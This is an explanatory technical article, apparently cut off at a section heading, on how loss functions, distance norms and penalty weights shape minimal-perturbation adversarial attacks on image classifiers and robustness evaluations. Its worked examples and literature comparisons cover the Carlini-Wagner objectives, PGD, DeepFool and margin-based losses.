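# Loss functions and constraints for generating minimal-perturbation adversarial examples

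## What a minimal adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, get it wrong. Most of the research uses images. For example, a neural network that labels a photograph correctly may label it an ostrich after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced this result with AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the period, and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The weakness had been shown before then, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists demonstrations against spam filters from 2004.

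The change to the input x is called the perturbation, written δ, and the altered input is x + δ. A large enough δ can fool any classifier, since it could replace the picture with a different one. The smallest δ that fools the classifier is more informative, because its size measures how close x is to an error.

### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of n numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three. The network turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. The vector of logits is written z. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. The softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it never changes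 the label.

The score margin, m(x), is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero, meaning the true class ties with another class for the highest logit. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) counts a tie as a success for the attacker, while *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) requires a strictly negative margin. The distance to the boundary is the same under either convention, but in practice an attack has to step slightly past the boundary to flip the label.

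Most attacks use gradients to choose the perturbation. Training uses the gradient of a loss with respect to the network's weights, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. This gives the rate at which the loss or the margin changes as each pixel gets brighter. Computing it exactly requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. Few real attackers have this access, but NIST explains that evaluators assume it to test how a system performs in the worst case.

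An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and untargeted if any wrong label will do. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out that running a targeted attack for each wrong class and keeping the closest result also solves the untargeted problem. A direct untargeted search takes less compute but is often less accurate.

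### Two ways to pose the search

The minimum-norm problem asks for the smallest change that works:

minimise D(x, x + δ)
subject to: the classifier mislabels x + δ, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

Here D is a distance measure, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted version, using Euclidean distance for D. If the classifier already mislabels x, the solution is δ = 0.

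The fixed-budget problem sets a limit ε in advance and looks for any error inside it:

maximise L(x + δ, y)
subject to: D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

L is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label y. The choice of loss matters a good deal, because some losses give the search almost no gradient to follow. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it both to attack networks and to train more robust ones. Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed region, the method moves the point to the nearest allowed one. When ε caps the change to each pixel separately, the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry,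 and the method clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Evaluators usually run PGD from several random starting points and keep the best result.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This led them to conjecture that no method using gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks could still exist. Two years later, Croce and Hein noted that PGD's step size may need careful retuning for each new network.

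Solving the minimum-norm problem also settles the fixed-budget problem for every ε. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest successful perturbation of an image x. An adversarial example exists within budget ε exactly when r(x) ≤ ε. Over a test set, the share of images with r(x) > ε is the robust accuracy at ε, and plotting it against ε gives the robust accuracy curve. PGD needs a separate run for each point on that curve. Conversely, given a reliable test of whether an adversarial example exists within any given ε, a binary search over ε converges to r(x).

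### Four norms

The distance D is usually a norm of δ, a single number for its size. Four are in common use:

- L0 counts the entries that change. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, however many of its three channels differ.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single entry.

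L1 and L2 are the cases p = 1 and p = 2 of the formula (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and L∞ is its limit as p grows. L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling δ doesn't change the number of nonzero entries, but it is still called one. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench* that perturbations go from sparse to dense as the norm goes from L0 to L∞, from changing a few pixels a lot to changing every pixel a little.

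Published distances are not always directly comparable, because papers scale them differently. Szegedy and colleagues divided the sum of squared pixel changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root. Their average of 0.058 for one small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each, therefore corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6.

### An example with exact answers

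Take an "image" with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a two-class linear classifier with score margin

m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5.

At x = (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1, so the classifier is correct, and the softmax gives the true class a probability of about 0.73. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.5, and the gradient of the margin is (3, 4) everywhere. To reach the boundary, a perturbation has to lower the margin by 1, which means 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = −1. Many perturbations satisfy that equation, and which of them is smallest depends on the norm.

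The shortest path to a line under L2 is the perpendicular, which runs along the gradient. Its length is the margin divided by the gradient's length, 1/√(3² + 4²) = 1/5 = 0.2. The perturbation is −(1/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.12, −0.16).

Under L∞, changing both pixels by t gives a perturbation of the same size as changing only one, so the minimal perturbation changes both. Lowering both by t reduces the margin by 7t, so t = 1/7 (about 0.143) is enough to bring the margin to zero.

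Under L1 the pixels share one total allowance. All of it should go to the pixel with the most effect per unit, which is x₂, and lowering x₂ by 1/4 = 0.25 does the job. (That is also a solution under L0, with one pixel changed.)

| Perturbation | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 minimum: (0, −0.25) | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L2 minimum: (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.28 | **0.2** | 0.16 |
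| L∞ minimum: (−0.143, −0.143) | 0.286 | 0.202 | **0.143** |

Each perturbation has the smallest value only in its own column. All three keep both pixels between 0 and 1, so the valid-image condition does not affect this example.

All three calculations follow the rule that the smallest distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, so the divisor is 5 for L2, 7 for L∞ and 4 for L1. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves the rule for every p from 1 to ∞. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which caps the change in the margin at the size of δ times the dual norm of the gradient. In the example, the change must be at least 1, so the size of δ must be at least 1 divided by the dual norm. The perturbations in the table reach that minimum.

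The fixed-budget version is just as easy to solve. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker can lower the margin only to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so no adversarial example exists within that budget. With a budget of 0.15, the margin can fall to −0.05, so an adversarial example does exist.

With more than two classes, a linear classifier has one such boundary for each wrong class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calculates the exact L2 distance to the nearest one by dividing each wrong class's logit gap to the predicted class by the L2 norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients, then taking the smallest result. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit, because the gap to a lower-scoring class may close faster as the input changes.

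### Why deep networks have no such formula

The formula is exact in the example because the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the boundary curves and the formula gives only a local estimate. DeepFool applies this estimate repeatedly. At each step it treats the network as linear around the current point and moves the input to where the boundary would be under that approximation. It stops when the label changes, with a final 2% overshoot to cross the boundary. The DeepFool paper describes the method as greedy and does not claim that it finds the minimum perturbation.

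A network built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is linear once the on/off state of every unit is fixed, so the exact rule applies within each region of input space where those states stay the same. But the number of regions can double with every unit whose state can vary. Checking whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the smallest L1 perturbation to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is now the number of neurons. They also report that Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons.

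Exact solvers are now mostly branch-and-bound searches, which split the problem into cases, but *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) still describes the computation they require as "generally unaffordable for practical use".

### What an attack's answer is worth

For most networks, evaluators rely on attacks, and an attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum perturbation size. If it finds a successful perturbation of size 0.3, the true minimum is at most 0.3, but it could be 0.29 or 0.03. If the attack finds nothing, the minimum may be large or the attack may be weak.

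A lower bound on the size of the minimal perturbation requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius. Methods that need less computation replace the network with a simpler relaxation, which, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains, yields a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. The region contains no adversarial example if this margin bound is positive, but a negative bound is inconclusive. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' certified radii were within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum.

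The early DeepFool experiments show how loose an attack's bound can be. On the image network GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.0019 times the L2 length of the image. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single signed gradient step, averaged 0.047, about 25 times as much. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, since the signed step is designed for L∞ and the test used one step size for the whole dataset. Still, relying on the single-step figure would have meant greatly overestimating the network's robustness.

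Stronger attacks come closer to the true minimum. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the remaining gap on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for the Reluplex solver. They started from the result of Carlini and Wagner's attack and used binary search to find the L∞ minimum to within 0.001. The solver finished 38 of 90 searches on the normally trained network. In those, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038, an improvement of about 12% per case. In many instances the true minimum was 30 or 40% below the attack's result, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. Nobody can run the same check on a large network.

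Evaluators accept this uncertainty because results at a single fixed budget can also mislead them. Risse and colleagues compared defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At an L∞ budget of ε = 1/255, PGD fooled a network trained on adversarial examples on 38% of test images and a network trained with a provable robustness loss on 43%. At 8/255 the order reversed, with PGD fooling the first network on 92% of images and the second on 73%. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that moving ε away from its conventional value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in benchmark rankings under L2. Minimal distances give the attack's success rate at every ε, so evaluators can see where the order of the defences changes.

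## Choosing a loss on the class scores

The minimum-norm problem requires the label to change, and gradient methods cannot use that condition directly. A function that is 0 while the classifier is right and 1 once it is wrong has zero gradient on both sides of the decision boundary. In the two-pixel example, the score margin's gradient, (3, 4), shows that darkening the second pixel helps more than darkening the first, but the 0/1 function's gradient does not.

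An attack therefore replaces the label with a function f of the class scores. For a targeted attack with target class t, Carlini and Wagner require that f(x + δ) ≤ 0 exactly when the classifier labels x + δ as t. If f can reach zero before the label changes, the search may settle on a perturbation that doesn't work, and if f stays positive after the label changes, the search may keep enlarging a perturbation that already works. Carlini and Wagner then minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ), where the penalty weight c sets how much f counts relative to the distance D.

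Many functions meet this requirement, or nearly meet it, and they lead gradient descent to quite different places.

### Seven candidate objectives

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on MNIST. In the table, pₜ and zₜ are the target's probability and logit, while pₘₐₓ and zₘₐₓ are the highest probability and logit among the other classes. Logarithms are natural. The "loss" in f1 is the usual training loss, the cross-entropy −log pₜ, which is small when the network gives the target a high probability.

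The results cover 1,000 random instances, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. For each instance, the attack used 20 steps of binary search to find c and ran 10,000 iterations of Adam at each step. Adam is a version of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each coordinate. The figures are for projected descent, which clips the pixels to the valid range after every iteration.

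| Objective | Formula as printed | Mean L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −loss + 1 | 4.11 | 100% |
| f2 | max(pₘₐₓ − pₜ, 0) | 15.06 | 74% |
| f3 | softplus(pₘₐₓ − pₜ) − log 2 | 15.84 | 74% |
| f4 | max(0.5 − pₜ, 0) | 7.60 | 71% |
| f5 | −log(2pₜ − 2) | 3.47 | 100% |
| f6 | max(zₘₐₓ − zₜ, 0) | **3.41** | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(zₘₐₓ − zₜ) − log 2 | 3.43 | 100% |

Among the candidate losses, f1 and f5 take the logarithm of the target class's probability, f2 to f4 use probabilities directly, and f6 and f7 use the difference between two logits.

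Two of the printed formulas, f1 and f5, cannot be right. f1 equals 1 + log pₜ, which falls as the target class becomes less likely, so minimising it would drive the image away from the target. The sign of the loss has to be reversed. In f5, the logarithm has no real value because its argument, 2pₜ − 2, is never positive when pₜ is a probability. The obvious repair is −log(2pₜ), which reaches zero when pₜ = 0.5. This is the cross-entropy minus log 2, so it has the same gradient as the repaired f1. The two should therefore have produced nearly the same distances, but the distances were 3.47 for f1 and 4.11 for f5. At least one of them probably ran in a form that neither the printed formula nor the obvious repair describes.

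A smaller problem is that "exactly" does not hold for f1, f4 and f5, which depend only on pₜ. With more than two classes, pₜ alone does not determine the label. Among ten classes, the target can be the predicted class with a probability of 0.2 if every other class is below 0.2, but not with 0.4 if another class has 0.45. The other four objectives compare the target's score with the highest score among the other classes, so they reach zero exactly when the two scores become equal.

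For an input u, the hinge, max(u, 0), and the softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), behave differently once the target leads. The hinge is then flat at zero, so only the distance term has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original until it meets the boundary again. The softplus is a smooth version of the hinge. After subtracting log 2, it is zero at a tie and keeps falling towards about −0.69 as the lead grows, so it still has a gradient after the label has changed, though a shrinking one. Carlini and Wagner built their final attack on f6 and added a confidence margin κ, which sets how far the target must lead before the hinge goes flat.

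### Reading the comparison

The two logit objectives and f5 produced perturbations within 2% of one another in size. The cross-entropy objective, f1, always succeeded, but its perturbations were about 21% larger than those of f6. The three objectives built on raw probabilities failed on more than a quarter of the instances, and when they succeeded, their perturbations were two to five times as large.

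Those distances are averaged over successful attacks only, which can make a poor objective look good. In a harder version of the test, the target was the class that was hardest to reach, and a change of variables kept the pixels valid. The mean distance was 2.93 for f2 and 6.03 for f6, but f2 succeeded only 18% of the time, compared with 100% for f6, so its average covered only the easy cases.

Carlini and Wagner write that cross-entropy (f1) performs worst, but f2, f3 and f4 all do worse in their results. They found the same ordering of objectives on CIFAR-10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the MNIST network was 99.5% accurate, so the comparison mostly concerns very confident classifiers.

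### Why one weight cannot suit a probability

Carlini and Wagner explain this by considering the first step of the search. At δ = 0 the distance is zero, so any move increases it. Gradient descent leaves the original image only if the class-score term falls faster than the distance rises, which requires c to be larger than 1 divided by the length of f's gradient. If f is nearly flat at that point, c must therefore be very large.

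They then moved in a straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 to its adversarial counterpart and recorded the target class's logit. The logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns a linear change in the logits into a logistic curve in the probabilities, which is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply.

So the gradient of a probability is tiny near the original image and large near the boundary. They report averages of about 2⁻²⁰, roughly one millionth, at the start and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary. The distance term then has almost no influence, so descent follows whichever direction reduces f fastest and ends up farther from the original image than necessary. When they let c range from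 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average for f4 was 10⁶.

The slopes are easy to calculate when there are only two classes. Each entry below is the size of the change in the loss per unit change in the true class's logit lead over the target. "Untargeted cross-entropy" is −log of the *true* class's probability, and an attack tries to raise this loss.

| True class's lead | f6 (logit hinge) | f4 (probability) | Targeted cross-entropy | Untargeted cross-entropy |
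|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 | 0.0000008 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| just above 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The hinge on the logits has a constant slope, so a single c can keep the two terms in proportion. The slope of f4, by contrast, grows by a factor of about 300,000.

The table also shows a gap in the explanation. Carlini and Wagner apply the explanation to f1 as well as f4, but it doesn't fit targeted cross-entropy in its standard form, because the logarithm cancels the effect of the small probability. With two classes, this loss equals f7 plus log 2. Its slope starts near 1 and only halves by the boundary, whereas the untargeted version starts flat. The targeted version's slope would explain the good result of f5, if f5 was really a cross-entropy, but not the weaker result of f1. The argument against raw probabilities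 in a penalty method is sound, but the argument against cross-entropy depends on which version the attack uses.

### Maximising the wrong quantity

A fixed-budget attack has no distance term to balance against the loss, so the size of the gradient matters less, but the gradient can still lead the attack in the wrong direction. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error. Minimizing it is a sensible way to train a network, since the error has to stay below the bound. An attack maximizes it instead, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error increases.

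Their example has ten classes. Suppose one perturbation within the budget gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight classes 0.10 each. The model still classifies the image correctly, and the cross-entropy is −log 0.11, about 2.2. Another perturbation within the budget gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. The model now misclassifies the image, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7. An attack that perfectly maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation, which makes the image appear robust.

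Robey and colleagues prove that logit differences avoid this. For each wrong class, their method finds the perturbation within the budget that maximises that class's logit minus the true class's logit. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the perturbation is an adversarial example. Otherwise, none exists within the budget, counting ties as correct classifications. The result holds for any network, and gradient methods can be applied to each maximisation.

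The guarantee holds only if the search finds the true maximum, which gradient ascent on a deep network may not do. The method also needs a separate search for each wrong class, which means nine searches for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with 1,000 classes. Still, the attack built this way matched AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on leading CIFAR-10 defences.

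### When the strongest rival keeps changing

The logit margin in f6 involves only the target and its strongest rival, and in a targeted attack the strongest rival may change from one iteration to the next. Suppose the target has a logit of 2.0 and two rivals have 3.0 and 2.9. A step that lowers the first rival's logit may raise the second's, and the next step may do the reverse. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) shows a CIFAR-10 image on which two classes alternated as the strongest rival until the attack ran out of iterations.

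On the defended networks examined, the prediction often switched back to the same class repeatedly during an attack. On one network, 226 of 512 sampled images had at least ten such switches at some perturbation budget, and on another 265 of 512 did.

Their alternative, the minimal-difference loss, adds up the shortfall against every class that is ahead of the target:

Σᵢ max(zᵢ + τ − zₜ, 0)

Here τ is a constant, 10⁻¹⁵, that handles exact ties. In the example the loss is 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9, and its gradient pushes both rival scores down at once. A class that scores below the target contributes nothing. When the target has the highest score, only the constant remains, and the gradient is zero.

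Lin and colleagues tested the loss on targeted attacks using Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with 100 iterations per attack. This loss produced on average 0.5 to 12.3% more adversarial examples than the older losses, depending on the dataset and the network. The extra terms added little running time. On one network, a batch of 512 images took 26.8 seconds, compared with 26.4 seconds for cross-entropy. For untargeted attacks, Lin and colleagues went back to a hinge on the ordinary score margin, because an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any one class scores higher than the true one and doesn't need to lower the scores of several other classes.

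A different failure can affect untargeted attacks when the gradient of one logit in the score margin outweighs the gradient of the other. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a one-dimensional input that the attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true class's logit quickly and the wrong class's logit slowly, so the margin shrinks at first and the attack goes right, but it reaches the limit with the label unchanged. Moving left would raise the wrong class's logit enough to change the label, but the gradient at the start leads the attack the other way.

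Ma and colleagues found the same thing in real networks. On four of five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, PGD did better when it raised only the strongest wrong logit than when it used the full margin. Their remedy, margin decomposition, first attacks one of the two logits, alternating between them across restarts, and then switches to the full margin. Of 17 defences published since 2018, six lost more than 2% of their measured robustness compared with the best earlier single attack. They identify label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence, as a major cause.

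### The return of the probability margin

The difference between two class probabilities was among the worst objectives in the 2016 comparison, but it has since become one of the strongest losses for fixed-budget attacks. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, maximise the strongest wrong class's probability minus the true class's probability, plus the squared distance between the network's probabilities on the original and altered images. This extra term steadies the early steps by giving more weight to classes whose probabilities have already moved a long way. The term's own weight then declines to zero so that it does not affect the final answer.

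Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the probability margin without the extra term and explain how it relates to the other losses. Let p be the true class's probability and q the strongest wrong class's. An attack can raise −log p, which is untargeted cross-entropy, or raise log q, which is targeted cross-entropy with the sign reversed. Adding the two with equal weight gives log q − log p. The softmax denominator cancels, so this equals the logit margin, the difference between the two classes' logits.

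Let p be the probability of the true class and q that of its strongest rival. The gradient of the probability margin, q − p, is p times the gradient of the untargeted loss, −log p, plus q times the gradient of the targeted loss, log q. This follows from ∇(−log p) = −∇p/p and ∇(log q) = ∇q/q. While p is much larger than q, the untargeted term dominates and the attack can move towards any wrong class. As q approaches p, the targeted term gains weight and the attack concentrates on the strongest rival.

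The tests covered 29 adversarially trained models from the top of public rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. With the attack procedure held fixed, the probability margin gave lower robust accuracy on every model than cross-entropy, the logit margin or the DLR loss, which divides the logit margin by another logit difference so that rescaling the logits has no effect. Robust accuracy was 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points lower than with the best of those three. The difference averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet, which has far more classes.

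These results are consistent with the 2016 ones because the two kinds of attack use the gradient differently. Carlini and Wagner's objective combines the loss with the distance, so a loss gradient of one millionth is far too small to offset the gradient of the distance. Xie and colleagues used PGD under an L∞ budget, which takes signed steps of the same size whether a gradient entry is 1 or one millionth. Their results give no reason to expect f2 to do any better in a penalty method today.

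### Cross-entropy with normalised gradients

The same reasoning partly restores the case for cross-entropy in minimum-norm attacks. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) name two difficulties with it in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the distance term. Also, because a trained network often gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the loss starts near zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to find a good step size.

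Their attack, DDN, has no distance term for the loss to outweigh. It enlarges the perturbation if the label is still correct and shrinks it if the label is wrong, regardless of the loss value. It also rescales every gradient to length 1 before taking a step. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, DDN did better than Carlini and Wagner's attack and processed 1,000 images in under 10 minutes, while theirs took more than 35 hours. This shows that cross-entropy is good enough once its size no longer matters, but not that it is the better loss, because most of the time saved comes from dropping the search for c.

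With two classes, the choice of loss doesn't matter, because the gradients of cross-entropy and the logit margin point in the same direction and differ only in length. With more classes the directions differ, because the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy is a sum of terms that each push towards one wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. If two wrong classes have probabilities of 0.16 and 0.14, the attack pushes towards both almost equally, and rescaling the gradient doesn't change this.

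How much cross-entropy weakens the attack varies. In the PGD tests by Xie and colleagues, cross-entropy typically left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 about two percentage points higher than the logit margin did, which means it missed adversarial examples that the margin found. On ten of the eleven ImageNet models, the gap was 1.4 points or less, and on three of those ten, cross-entropy was very slightly stronger.

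Normalising also cannot restore information lost to rounding or underflow (when a number becomes too small for the computer to represent). Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attributes part of cross-entropy's weakness to these errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a true-class probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower the true class's logit becomes zero. A version of cross-entropy that rescales the logits to reduce these errors outperformed plain cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

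### What speaks for each loss

For a minimum-norm attack that adds a weighted loss to the distance, the hinge on the logit difference is the best-supported choice. Its slope is constant until the attack succeeds and zero afterward, and it gave the smallest distances in the 2016 comparison. The softplus version is nearly as good, but raw probabilities are a poor choice.

If the attack is targeted and several classes lie between the true label and the target, the minimal-difference loss is worth its negligible extra computation. Cross-entropy suits attacks that normalise their gradients, and every deep-learning library already includes it. It also spreads its gradient across classes, which may help when the highest-scoring wrong class at the start does not lead to an adversarial example.

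For fixed-budget attacks, the probability margin has the strongest record, though its lead is small and depends on the setting. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, compared attacks on ten robust models under an L1 budget and a per-pixel cap. The probability-margin attack had the highest success rate on all four ImageNet models, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, but it also used its own optimisation procedure, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. DLR was ahead on four of the six CIFAR models, tied on one and narrowly behind on the other. Cross-entropy came last on all six CIFAR models but beat DLR on three of the four ImageNet models. When Shirian and Vadaei added a term that steers the perturbation towards sensitive pixels, the logit margin did best on CIFAR-10, DLR on CIFAR-100 and the probability margin on ImageNet.

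A loss that is weaker on average still finds some adversarial examples that a stronger one misses. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, Lin and colleagues found that in every 10,000 attempts, the minimal-difference loss alone succeeded on 234 images and cross-entropy alone on 124. The closest adversarial example for a given image may come from either loss, so evaluators with enough compute run more than one attack and keep the best result. Xie and colleagues paired their probability-margin attack with one that tries several target classes in turn. The pair gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, in about a quarter of the time.

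## Combining the loss with a distance penalty

Once a function f of the class scores stands in for the label, the minimum-norm problem becomes

minimise D(x, x + δ)
subject to: f(x + δ) ≤ 0, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

Gradient descent lowers a single quantity. It has no rule for lowering D while holding f at or below zero. Lagrangian relaxation removes the constraint on f and adds f to the objective instead:

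minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ)
subject to: every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The penalty weight c sets how much extra distance is worth accepting for a given reduction in f. At c = 2, adding one unit of distance lowers the total objective if it reduces f by more than half a unit. If c is too low, changing the label adds more to the distance term than it removes from the weighted loss, so the optimum keeps the original label.

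The weight at which the two terms balance comes from the geometry of the constrained problem. At the smallest successful δ, no small move can shorten δ without raising f. If both functions are smooth there and no pixel is at its limit, the gradients of D and f therefore point in opposite directions:

∇D = −λ∇f.

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the smallest distance grows as the requirement on f becomes stricter. For example, requiring f ≤ −0.1 instead of f ≤ 0 raises the smallest distance by about 0.1λ.

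### The two-pixel example with a penalty

In the two-pixel example the score margin starts at 1, its gradient is (3, 4), and the boundary is 0.2 away under L2. Take f to be the margin and D the squared L2 distance, which Carlini and Wagner use in their L2 attack. Moving a distance t straight down the gradient costs t² and leaves a margin of 1 − 5t, and no other direction lowers the margin as much for the same distance. With a hinge on the margin, the relaxed objective is

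t² + c·max(1 − 5t, 0).

Before the boundary its slope is 2t − 5c, which is zero at t = 2.5c. That point reaches the boundary, t = 0.2, when c = 0.08, so the multiplier is 0.08. (As a check, pushing the margin to −0.1 takes a squared distance of 0.0484 instead of 0.04, an increase of about 0.1 × 0.08.)

| c | Best distance with the hinge | Best distance without the hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.1 (label unchanged) | 0.1 (label unchanged) |
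| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.71 (both pixels black) |

If the weight c is below 0.08, the attack fails with or without the hinge. At 0.08 and above, the hinge keeps the optimal perturbation at length 0.2, because the loss is flat past the boundary and moving further only increases the distance penalty. Without the hinge, f keeps falling below zero, so a larger c pushes the perturbation further past the boundary than misclassification requires. At c = 0.16, the perturbation is twice as long as necessary.

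Squaring the distance changes the effect of c. With plain L2 distance t, the objective is t + c·max(1 − 5t, 0), which has a constant slope of 1 − 5c up to the boundary. The optimum is therefore the original image for any c below 0.2 and the boundary for any c above it. With squared distance, every positive c moves the image, because t² is flat at t = 0. Carlini and Wagner use the plain norm in their general objective and the squared norm in their L2 attack, so a good value of c for one is not necessarily good for the other.

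### Weight on the distance: the L-BFGS attack

The original attack by Szegedy and colleagues puts the weight on the other term:

minimise c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, t)

where t is now the target class and the loss falls as the network becomes more confident in it. The two layouts are interchangeable. Dividing D + c·f by c gives (1/c)·D + f, which has the same minimiser, so a weight on the distance is the reciprocal of a weight on the loss.

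When the weight, a, is on the distance instead of the loss, however, the search runs in the opposite direction. In the two-pixel example with squared distance and targeted cross-entropy, a = 10 gives a perturbation of length 0.14, which fails. At a = 6.25 the perturbation reaches the boundary at 0.2, and at a = 1 it overshoots to about 0.485. The closest adversarial example therefore needs the largest a that still succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues ask for the smallest, which would be right for a weight on the loss, but their printed formula puts the weight on the distance. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, makes the same mistake. It places c on the distance and then describes raising c until the attack succeeds, although each increase makes success less likely. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) puts the weight on the loss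 and correctly looks for the lowest value that works.

The attack takes its name from its optimiser, L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and uses it to choose better steps. The version used here also keeps each pixel within its allowed range. Such methods are usually too computationally demanding for training a network, but an attack has only one variable per input value. Tabacof and Valle had 784 variables for MNIST and 146,523 for their ImageNet network, while the larger networks of the time had hundreds of millions of weights.

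Szegedy and colleagues state that the penalty gives the exact answer for convex losses and an approximation for neural networks. The claim about convex losses holds for two classes. With more classes, cross-entropy acts on several of them at once, so the path it traces can meet the boundary somewhere other than the closest point, even on a linear classifier.

A later rerun provides a rough check on the average distortion of 0.065 that Szegedy and colleagues reported. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports 0.089 over 900 L-BFGS examples on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Separately trained networks have different decision boundaries, so the gap may not come from the attack.

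Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack keeps the distance penalty but replaces cross-entropy with the hinge on the logits and L-BFGS with Adam. It optimises a new variable that a tanh function maps into the range of valid pixel values.

### Whether some weight makes the problems equivalent

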